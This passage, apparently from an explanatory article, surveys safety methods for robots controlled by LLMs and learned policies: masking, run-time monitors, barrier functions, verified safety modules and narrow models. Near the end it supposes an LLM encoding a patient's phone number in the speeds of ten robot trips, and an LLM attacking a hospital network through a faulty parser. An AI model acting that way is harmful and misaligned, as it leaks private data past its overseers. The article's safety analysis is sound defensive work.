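The paper includes an example with four actions, which could be four exits from a junction in the hospital:

| Exit | Policy's probability | After masking the ward | Chance of finishing safely | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the isolation ward | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Service corridor with the locked door | 30% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Crowded main corridor | 7% | 18% | 25% | 33% |
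| Long way round by the courtyard | 4% | 9% | 100% | 67% |

Masking the isolation ward raises the probability of the dead end from 30% to 73%. Text decoders have the same problem when a permitted first token leads mainly to forbidden commands, and $Z$ corresponds to the completion probability $c$ in that case. But a robot can't discard its first attempt and start again, because it has already driven into the corridor.

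### Guessing which futures remain open

Computing $Z$ exactly would require knowing every possible future, so Nguyen and colleagues built an approximate method called Viability-Corrected Sampling (VICS). Its general version, VICS-G, works as follows:

1. The policy picks an action as usual.
2. A gate checks for warning signs. It intervenes if the action repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition. Otherwise the robot carries out the action.
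3. If the gate intervenes, the software collects the policy's 12 most likely actions, removes those that fail basic safety and feasibility checks, and scores the rest.
4. The robot carries out the highest-scoring action if a final check approves it, and the original action if not.

The score is

$$S(a) = \log\pi(a) + \lambda_c\,\hat\rho(a) + \eta\,z(a)$$

where $\hat\rho$ estimates the immediate risk and $z$ stands in for the future. VICS-G doesn't simulate anything to compute $z$. It adds small bonuses for actions such as turning and moving forward, and subtracts points for repeating recent actions. This can help a robot that keeps bumping into the same chair, but it contains no information about a locked door at the end of a corridor.

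The paper acknowledges a further risk from the gate. When the delivery robot first turns into the service corridor, it hasn't failed, collided or broken a prohibition, so the gate accepts the move and the software never compares it with the courtyard route. The paper's measure of the resulting loss uses $\log Z$, which is minus infinity for a dead end, so no finite bound applies when the gate accepts a move into one.

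Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on three kinds of simulated household task, each with a standard policy and one trained for safety. Across these six settings, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. The largest reduction came when the standard policy searched for objects: its safety cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 per episode, while its success rate fell from 78.0% to 75.5%.

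A simpler decoder, which scored only immediate risk and intervened at every step, had a lower safety cost than VICS-G in all six settings. But its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower than the original policy's, and its episodes were shorter. A robot that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything, so a low safety cost means little without the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues based this decoder on SafeDec's soft version, but it doesn't predict the robot's next position as SafeDec does, so its results don't show how SafeDec would have performed.

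There is little evidence that estimating the future produced VICS-G's improvement. Setting $\eta$ to zero, which removes $z$ and leaves everything else in place, changed cost and violations by amounts small enough to be due to chance in all six settings. For the standard policy searching for objects, success was 3 percentage points higher without $z$. The gate and the penalties for retrying failed moves probably account for more of the reduction in cost.

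In a more direct version of the method, the software paused once near the start of an episode, simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, and chose the action that most often led to safe completion. The robot completed 52 of 172 object-fetching tasks without any safety cost, compared with 48 for VICS-G. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Four futures are also far fewer than the theory calls for. The paper gives a number of simulations per action that is enough to identify the best action with a chosen level of confidence. If $N$ is the number of actions, $z_{\min}$ the smallest non-zero value of $Z$, and the best action's ideal probability is $e^{\Delta}$ times that of the runner-up, then with $\beta = \lambda = 0$ the required number for confidence $1-\delta$ is

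$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\,z_{\min}^2\,(1-e^{-\Delta/4})^2}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

At the hospital junction, $N$ is 4, $z_{\min}$ is 0.25 and the courtyard's ideal probability is twice that of the main corridor. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,600 simulated futures for each exit. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula allows for the worst case. But each simulation would have to include the policy, the building and the people in it until the delivery ended, and any errors would affect the choice of exit.

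### Rules with deadlines

Engineers can avoid a narrower kind of dead end without simulating the whole task. Suppose the delivery robot must reach its charger within 60 steps. SafeDec's one-step predictions help little with this rule, because the robot can't break it until step 60, when it may be across the building from the charger.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, add a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For each action the main policy could take, the software predicts the path that would result if the robot took that action and then followed the second policy until the deadline. An action is acceptable if the robustness of this path is positive. If $S_t$ is the set of acceptable actions, the robot chooses from

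$$\pi^*(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{a' \in S_t}\pi(a')} & \text{if } a \in S_t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the delivery robot is ten metres from its charger, facing directly away, with 60 steps left. To reach the charger, it needs six turns of 30 degrees and 50 forward steps, 56 steps in all, which leaves four to spare. Each step away from the charger uses two spare steps, one for the step itself and one to return. After two such steps, the robot needs all 58 remaining steps to reach the charger. The software then masks forward and stop, so the robot has to start turning.

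The formula for $\pi^*$ is the same as for hard masking, and the two methods differ only in how they decide which actions to allow. Yüksel and Aksaray derived the formula by finding the distribution closest to the main policy's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that gives unacceptable actions no probability. This minimizes the divergence one step at a time, so it doesn't contradict the finding that masking can greatly distort the probabilities of whole sequences.

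The robot will meet the deadline because the second policy can still satisfy the rule after every step. It can do so at the start, and every action in $S_t$ leads to a state from which it still can. $S_t$ is never empty, because it always contains the second policy's own next action. If the main task ends early, the second policy takes over and finishes satisfying the rule.

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method in a simulated house with the same three navigation policies that Kapoor and colleagues used. The robot's task was to find a laptop. It also had to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others, a rule that the main policy didn't know about. They trained the second policy in two ways, called funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times:

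| Main policy | Laptop found, no rule enforced | Laptop found, funnel | Laptop found, TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The robot obeyed the rule in every run with the method and in no run without it. The second result is unsurprising, since without the method the robot had no reason to visit the three regions.

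The difference between the last two columns shows how much the second policy matters. The software allows an action only if that policy can recover from it, so a less capable policy leads it to forbid actions that would have been fine. SPOC lost the most, probably because it had learned only by imitating shortest paths and coped badly when following the rule led it somewhere unfamiliar. The method keeps the robot out of situations where it can no longer follow the rule, but not out of those where it can no longer complete the task, so a robot can reach its charger on time and still fail to find the laptop.

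The proof again assumes that the robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts. It also assumes a fixed map that shows the walls and every region named in the rule. Suppose the delivery robot has no steps to spare and its wheels slip on a wet floor, so one forward step moves it only 0.1 metres. No action then leads to the charger in time, and $S_t$ is empty. The software follows the second policy until the deadline, and the robot ends up just short of the charger. After the deadline, the main policy chooses freely again.

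## What can the controller beneath the interface guarantee?

The proof of the ward speed limit covered only the speed the software requests. The engineers still had to show that the robot can brake in time, which depends on the controller, the brakes and the floor. Protections at this level act after the robot has accepted a command and work the same way whether it came from an LLM, a vision-language-action policy or a technician with a joystick.

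### The highest speed from which the robot can stop

Suppose the delivery robot's laser scanner detects a parked trolley $d$ = 1.0 metre away. The brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the measurement (the reaction time $\tau$) and then slow the robot at $a$ = 2 m/s².

At speed $v$, the robot travels $v\tau$ during the reaction time. Braking then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$. The robot stops before the trolley if

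$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Solving this quadratic for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad} = -0.2 + \sqrt{0.04 + 4} \approx 1.81 \text{ m/s}$$

A command for 2.4 m/s is well-formed, but the robot would need 1.68 metres to stop from that speed and would hit the trolley at about 1.65 m/s. If the robot is moving slowly when the command arrives, the controller lets it accelerate to no more than 1.81 m/s. This limit falls as the trolley gets closer, to 1.23 m/s at half a metre and 0.82 m/s at a quarter of a metre.

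The guarantee depends on accurate figures for braking and delay. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², a robot travelling at 1.81 m/s that starts to react one metre from the trolley will hit it at 1.28 m/s. Engineers therefore have to set the speed limit for the weakest braking they expect, which here would lower it to 1.32 m/s, even on dry floors.

### Handing control to something simpler

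The braking limit is an example of run-time assurance, in which software passes on an untrusted controller's commands while they are safe and changes them when they aren't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that this software doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so that controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

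A common way to build such a system is the Simplex design, which served as a baseline in the tests of masking. A monitor tracks the robot's state and switches from the complex controller to the simple one. It must do so while the simple controller can still recover. If that controller can only brake in a straight line, the monitor must switch before the delivery robot's speed exceeds $v_{\max}$.

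In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, the same as the delivery robot's. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor. The monitor used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to determine which of three zones around an obstacle the rover was in. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

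The network and the safety software ran on one circuit board but in two isolated virtual machines, and only the safety side could send commands to the motors. This gives the effect exclusivity that Moon and Varshney's theorem requires. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety side triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones cut the speed on the bends, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

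The rover's wheels slipped on the floor, so Nesti and colleagues set the zone distances by experiment and tested them by driving the rover at a wall at nearly full speed. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s. But protection at the sides then depends on the untrusted half of the system, and their simulated attack removed the 1 m/s limit.

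A Simplex system also needs a rule for returning control. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in the traditional design stays in control permanently once it takes over. A delivery robot built that way might brake for one visitor and then move slowly for the rest of its shift. Phan and colleagues add reverse switching, which returns control to the complex controller.

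Engineers may also want a backup that is more capable than a brake, but such controllers are hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that runtime checks can replace this verification. In one case study, their architecture provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

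### The smallest correction that keeps the robot safe

Switching controllers is abrupt, whereas a control barrier function lets software adjust a command only as much as safety requires. This function, $h(x)$, is zero or positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe and negative when it is unsafe.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the robot's motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, such as an acceleration. The function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available input satisfies

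$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but not at all when $h$ is zero. If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

If the model's input is $u_{\text{model}}$, the software solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, many times a second:

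$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the model's input already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the robot gets the nearest input that does.

For the delivery robot, the distance $d$ alone would be a poor choice of $h$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which the motors can't alter instantly. Ames and colleagues show how to build a better function from an evasive manoeuvre, by setting $h$ to the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began that manoeuvre now. For full braking, ignoring the reaction time, that is

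$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With acceleration $u$ as the input, the inequality becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the robot is one metre from the trolley and approaching it at 1.5 m/s, and the latest command tells it to accelerate at 1 m/s². Then $h$ is 0.44 metres. With $\gamma = 5$, the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.92 m/s². With $\gamma = 2$, the filter limits acceleration to at most −0.83 m/s², so the robot has to start braking gently. Both settings are safe in the mathematical model, but the larger $\gamma$ delays the braking and leaves less room for errors.

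A barrier function can also help a robot recover from a violation. If noise or a modelling error puts the robot slightly outside the safe set, the inequality requires $h$ to rise, so the filter steers the robot back, provided the motors can produce the required input. The strict mask in SafeDec would instead block every action in that situation.

### Predicting every place the robot could reach

The formula for $h$ assumes that the engineers know exactly how the robot brakes. Reachability analysis replaces each uncertain number with a range, then calculates every state the robot might reach.

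Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, brakes at between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s², and takes between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds to react. It stops after 0.54 metres in the best case and 0.93 metres in the worst. A trolley one metre away is beyond the worst-case stopping distance, so the robot can safely continue for now. If the trolley were 0.8 metres away, stopping in time would be possible but not guaranteed, so the software would have to intervene earlier.

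For more complicated robots, Hobbs and colleagues describe software that simulates a backup manoeuvre from the present state. If the path avoids every forbidden state and ends somewhere the robot can remain safely, such as at rest, the present state is safe. This is usually much easier than finding a formula for all safe states in advance, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Nesti and colleagues say that full reachability analysis may need too much memory and computing time for a robot that must respond immediately.

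### Safe movements that go nowhere

A filter that makes the smallest correction can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a robot arm's gripper is moving towards a shelf at 8 cm/s and along it at 6 cm/s, and the barrier permits only 3 cm/s towards the shelf. The filter sensibly reduces the 8 to 3 and leaves the 6 unchanged. But if the target is directly behind a flat obstacle, the movement has no sideways part to preserve, so the gripper halts in front of the obstacle. If someone nudges it sideways, the policy moves it back. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) calls such a stopping point an asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

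Researchers now attach barrier filters to vision-language-action policies, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Park, Hong and colleagues tested one such filter, AEGIS, on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks with obstacles. AEGIS avoided collisions in 64.7% of episodes and completed the task in 62.8%, but did both in only 47.2%.

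They then added guidance for getting past an obstacle. The software adds up the policy's next few movements to predict the gripper's path. If the path enters an obstacle's danger area, the software plans one route around the left and one around the right, scores both, and makes the optimisation favour the better one. The optimisation must still satisfy the barrier inequality. With this guidance, the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions rose to 49.7%, while the average episode took 8% longer.

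The improvement is weak evidence for the guidance. Judging from the percentages, each method was tested on about 320 episodes, so 2.5 percentage points is about eight episodes, and results got worse on one of the four groups of tasks. The collisions in roughly a third of episodes are more striking, since both versions enforced the barrier as a hard constraint. The constraint applies to a simplified scene in which obstacles are ellipsoids, and the path check treats the gripper as a point. Both could miss contact by the elbow or by a held object, though the paper doesn't break down the causes of the collisions.

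### Spaces that contain only safe actions

Another option is to redefine what the policy's outputs mean, so that every output produces a safe movement. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) does this with a method called ATACOM. The robot's safe positions form a surface in the space of all its possible positions, and ATACOM maps each action to a movement along that surface. If a mallet must stay on a table, for example, actions can slide it in any direction but can't press it into the table or lift it off. This resembles total decodability, where every sequence of tokens stands for some movement, with the added condition that the movement is safe.

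The method requires engineers to know the robot's state and to have equations for how actions change it, in the same form that barrier functions use. They must also write each safety limit as a smooth function. Limits on joint angles or the height of a mallet are easy to write this way, but Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that listing every limit for a particular scene can be demanding.

They tested the layer on a real arm playing air hockey, controlled by Octo, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned for the game. The arm had to hit a puck into a goal without striking the table or exceeding its joint limits. With the layer, the arm stayed within the limits throughout training and scored more often as training progressed. Without it, the arm seriously violated the limits, and the violations grew with further training, even though the demonstrations it learned from were safe. The layer also improved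 performance here, probably because hitting the table keeps the mallet from hitting the puck well.

### Verifying a small part of a large policy

All these methods treat the learned policy as a black box. Verifying the policy itself would be more informative, since engineers would know before deployment where it needs correcting. A neural network verifier takes a condition on the inputs and a description of bad outputs, then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces a bad output. If none exists, the network never produces a bad output when the condition is met.

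This search is too hard for a large policy. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a verifier may have to consider $2^{64}$ combinations for 64 units. Practical tools eliminate most of these, but a policy has far more units. The property is also hard to state when the input is an image, because nobody can write a precise condition that covers every picture of a trolley 20 centimetres away. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also considers complete verification of realistic learned systems infeasible and recommends limiting their authority while they run.

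*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the problem by dividing the policy in two. In its framework, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a large Controller module compresses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, $z$, each between −1 and 1. A small Safety module then chooses the action based on $z$ and readings $s$ from safety sensors. In one version, the Controller is based on a vision-language model with about 256 million parameters. The Safety module has two layers of 32 units and, by a simple count, about 2,000 parameters.

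Each property has the form

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action} \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{unsafe}}(\mathcal{R}) \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{n}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a range of sensor readings, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of actions forbidden in that range, and $n$ is the length of the list. Since the property must hold for every $z$, it holds even if the Controller misreads the image or the instruction. This is the same reasoning that let the containment theorem cover every command an LLM could emit.

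Corsi and colleagues verified properties for three simulated settings:

- **Playground:** a disc in a square arena must not move towards a boundary when it is within the outer tenth of the arena on that side. There are four properties, one for each side.
- **Indoor navigation:** a Stretch 2, a wheeled household robot, can turn left, turn right or go forward. It has 11 LiDAR rays across the half-circle in front. Five properties forbid going forward when rays in a given group read 0.2 metres or less, and four of them also forbid turning towards an obstacle on that side.
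- **Outdoor navigation:** a four-legged Unitree GO2 must not walk outwards when it is within two metres of the edge of its 16-metre-square area. Ten properties cover different edges and headings, since walking backwards can also take it out.

Verification identifies a certified region of the Safety module's inputs. For inputs in the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action without further checks. For all other inputs, a shield replaces any unsafe action.

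| Setting | Certified share of inputs | Task success without shield | Violations without shield | Task success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action Controller | 91.2% | 80.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

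With the shield, there were no violations in any setting. The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, but engineers need to run it only once before deployment.

Corsi and colleagues describe the performance losses as small, which is fair for three of the four settings. In the fourth, replacing about one action in 90 cut task success by 11.9 percentage points. That setting also had a larger certified region than the custom indoor setting but needed far more corrections. The certified share counts all possible inputs equally, but a robot encounters only a small, unrepresentative part of them.

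The certificate is also less absolute than the word suggests. The verifier samples inputs, and aims to ensure with 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region is actually unsafe. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most

$$\rho\,\bar{d}\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share and $\bar{d}$ measures how heavily the robot concentrates on its most-visited inputs. If it visited all inputs equally, $\bar{d}$ would be 1, and the custom indoor version would break a rule in at most 0.4% of steps. If it visited some inputs 50 times as often as average, the bound would rise to about 20%.

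They also tested a version on a physical Stretch 2 in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot completed 11 of 18 runs with the shield and 11 of 18 without it, but collided in five runs without the shield and none with it. Zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. In one failure, the tracking system gave the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the Safety module used LiDAR to detect them.

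The properties themselves leave gaps. Neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, so at 0.2 metres a pole up to about six centimetres wide could fit between two of them. A ray with no valid reading counts as three metres of clear space. Corsi and colleagues also point out that their properties can't express rules that require understanding the scene, such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

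### Certified stops

Factories have long used protective functions that are far simpler than any of these. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for them in ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists the following functions among others:

- an emergency stop, which a person triggers
- a protective stop, which safeguarding equipment can trigger, for example when someone opens a gate
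- monitoring of speed limits, and of whether a robot that should be standing still has moved
- limits on stopping time and stopping distance
- speed and separation monitoring, which adjusts or stops the robot according to its distance from people
- limits on power and force, for robots that may touch people

Separation monitoring extends the braking calculation to an obstacle that moves. If a person walks towards the delivery robot at speed $w$, they cover $w(\tau + v/a)$ before it stops, so the condition becomes

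$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right) \le d$$

With the person one metre away and walking at 1 m/s, the highest safe speed falls from 1.81 to about 1.04 m/s. Even then, the calculation ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

The standard also has requirements for the performance of safety functions, fault detection and communications. These requirements concern functional safety, which is whether a protective function will work when needed, including after a component fails. The new edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

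Engineers keep these functions independent of the planner partly so that the planner can't delay them. The 1.81 m/s limit assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If sharing a computer with the LLM increased the braking software's reaction time to 0.5 seconds, the robot would need 1.72 metres to stop from that speed. Nesti and colleagues also note that neural networks usually run on large operating systems with many outside libraries, which give attackers more ways in.

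Independence also makes certification practical. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, and that a more complex main controller doesn't make the verification harder. A hospital could replace its robot's LLM every few months and keep the same certified safety controller.

The hospital couldn't rely on this standard, however, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. Its safety functions are still a useful model, but the delivery robot would need certification under other rules.

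### When no correction is safe

Every protection described so far assumes that the robot begins in a state from which it can stay safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver or controller could prevent the collision.

The delivery robot could enter such a state even if its controller works correctly. Suppose it is travelling at 2.4 m/s along an empty corridor when someone pushes a trolley out of a side room, one metre ahead. With $\gamma = 2$, the barrier inequality requires braking at 2.73 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 2 m/s². The quadratic program therefore has no solution, and the software needs a separate instruction for this case. The obvious choice is to brake as hard as possible, which lowers the speed at impact from 2.4 to 1.65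 m/s.

To rule out this collision, the controller would have to treat every closed door as though a trolley were already in front of it. A robot half a metre from a door could then travel at no more than 1.23 m/s, so it would have to move slowly along the full length of a corridor lined with doors.

Safety rules can also conflict. In FEARL's indoor setting, the rules forbid turning left or going forward when an obstacle is close on the left, and turning right or going forward when one is close on the right. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, all three of the robot's actions are forbidden, so a shield has none left to choose. The action set needs a stop action, as the hospital's original interface did.

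Stopping isn't always safe either. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding path as its safe state. A delivery robot can stop almost anywhere, but if it stops in an emergency exit, it may block people trying to get out.

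## Does using a specialised model make the guarantees stronger?

The containment proof and the braking limit hold whichever model chooses the command, so replacing the hospital's LLM with a model trained only for errands wouldn't make either stronger. But the new model might choose the right command more often, and engineers might be able to prove something about the model itself.

### Narrow interfaces and narrow models

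Designers can limit what a model may output, and they can limit what it has learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats these as separate measures. Training a system on limited data for one task narrows its abilities, while giving it only the controls of a car narrows its possible actions. A robot can have either limit without the other:

| | Narrow interface | Wide interface |
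|---|---|---|
| General model | An LLM that can only call `go(place, speed)` | An LLM that sets every joint angle of an arm |
| Specialised model | An errand model that can only call `go(place, speed)` | A policy trained for one arm task that can output any of $256^6$ movements at each step |

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) mentions RoboDawn, a real system in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controls a robot through a set of discrete actions.

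A smaller set of commands is easier to check, but that benefit comes from the interface, not the model. Suppose the hospital buys a robot that only carries blood samples between five places. It needs 5 × 10 = 50 commands, which are easier to check than 1,000. An engineer could restrict a general LLM to the same 50 commands and get the same proof.

### What specialisation can add

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) made an early case for using both limits together. He was writing about superintelligent problem solvers, but his method would also suit less capable systems. Developers would first compress a capable AI into the smallest system that could still learn. They would then teach each copy only the knowledge its speciality requires, and audit that knowledge. Each copy would start every task from the same saved state, so it couldn't carry information from one task to the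 next. It would receive tasks and return results through a fixed interface, in a format specific to its field.

An errand model built this way would learn the names of the wards and the signs of an urgent request, but nothing about computer networks. It would also start each errand with no memory of the last one, so the automaton, which is ordinary software, would still have to record whether the robot had visited the disinfection bay.

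The errand model's limited abilities would be useful if the interface failed. If a faulty parser let a model run arbitrary code, a general LLM might be able to attack the hospital's network, while the errand model would lack the skills to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do little besides drive. The car could still run someone over, so this benefit is separate from physical safety.

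A narrow job also makes testing more informative. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), engineers can characterise, audit and certify a narrow system's behaviour on inputs like its training data. If the errand model handles 3,000 representative requests without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, because

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The same calculation works for a general LLM doing the same job. In both cases it stops applying when the requests change, such as when the hospital opens a new ward.

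The strongest technical argument for specialisation is that a small network is easier to analyse, as with FEARL's safety module of about 2,000 parameters. However, specialised models are often large. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) says that developers usually make them by fine-tuning a general model, which doesn't make the network smaller.

Training a small model from scratch can also fail. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to output whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training also included four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and that some skills don't need broad training. For example, a self-driving car can learn to drive without training on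 a large body of text.

Researchers also tried to narrow a broad network by removing the neurons that mattered least to one skill. With a little further training, the network could often recover part of a skill they had meant to remove. An extra stage of training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero worked better. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an errand model fine-tuned from an LLM has lost the LLM's other abilities.

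### What a specialised model may miss

Suppose a nurse says, "Take these to pathology. One of the tubes is leaking." An errand model that has learned to pick out places and signs of urgency outputs `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)`. A general LLM was trained on text about infection control, so it is more likely to recognise that the robot shouldn't carry a leaking tube along a public corridor. The hospital would benefit from that knowledge only if the interface included a command such as `no_action()`.

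Some evidence on breadth and safety comes from Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. They tested robot policies in 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware and fragile objects. OpenVLA-oft is built on a vision-language model with broad pretraining. RDT and DP generate movements by diffusion, and ACT learns by imitating demonstrations. The table shows how often each policy completed its task and whether it broke a safety limit:

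| Policy | Success, safe | Success, unsafe | Failure, safe | Failure, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

A policy that achieves less can still break limits more often. ACT broke a limit in 49% of episodes, compared with 21% for OpenVLA-oft. When Lyu and colleagues added hazards and reduced the space around objects, DP and ACT also deteriorated fastest of the five policies in that test.

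These results count against the idea that a narrower policy is automatically safer. They don't prove that breadth caused the difference, because the policies also have different designs and OpenVLA-oft was better at the tasks. Ambiguous or malicious instructions made the policies markedly less safe, even those built on broadly pretrained vision-language models.

### How much can 1,000 commands do?

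Choosing one of the delivery robot's 1,000 commands conveys about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000$). The arm policy in the first table conveys 48 bits at every step. By this measure, an LLM limited to `go(place, speed)` has much less freedom than a specialised policy that moves an arm.

But the 10-bit limit applies to one command. A plan with 20 commands has

$$1000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

possible sequences, or about 199 bits. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. The robot could spend all night travelling between an infectious ward and the other wards, for example, without exceeding a speed limit. It could even leak information. Ten speeds are enough to represent the digits 0 to 9, so an LLM with access to patient records could use ten trips between ordinary departments to reveal a ten-digit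 phone number to anyone timing the robot.

An engineer can prove that the disinfection rule holds for all plans of any length, however many there are, by checking 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 transitions, because the rule's automaton has only three states. That proof covers only the disinfection rule, and a plan that obeys every written rule can still do harm that nobody thought to forbid. A specialised model would probably make most of the strange plans less likely, but if it uses the same interface, it can still produce any of them unless its own structure or another check rules them out.

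Specialised models can also have broad abilities when combined. Drexler warned that safe components could form a risky system. If the hospital connects its errand model to one model that operates lifts and another that unlocks doors, together they could take a robot into areas where none of them could take it alone.

### Frontier models on RoboColiseum

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on RoboColiseum, a simulated testing platform for robots: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The models acted through a checked interface called Agent2Act.

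At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's measured state and a short history of its actions. It can also request depth measurements. It outputs an objective, candidate movements, gripper commands and a predicted result. Agent2Act checks whether the robot can physically make each movement and whether the output follows the interface's rules. It then carries out the highest-ranked candidate that passes. If none passes, it returns the reasons to the model, which generates a new output.

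The models attempted each case once, without task-specific guidance. Huang and colleagues compared their scores with those of four leading robot policies from the platform's public leaderboard. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group, out of 100:

| Track | Four general models | Four robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 85.9–99.4 | 81.7–89.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 69.4–82.5 | 47.3–74.4 |
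| General manipulation | 38.8–46.7 | 63.2–66.1 |
| Robustness | 70.4–80.4 | 68.0–86.5 |
| Overall | 66.9–76.3 | 65.0–77.5 |

The general models were better than the policies at working out which object to move and where to put it, but all four policies beat every general model at physically handling objects. The general models all scored zero on stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps.

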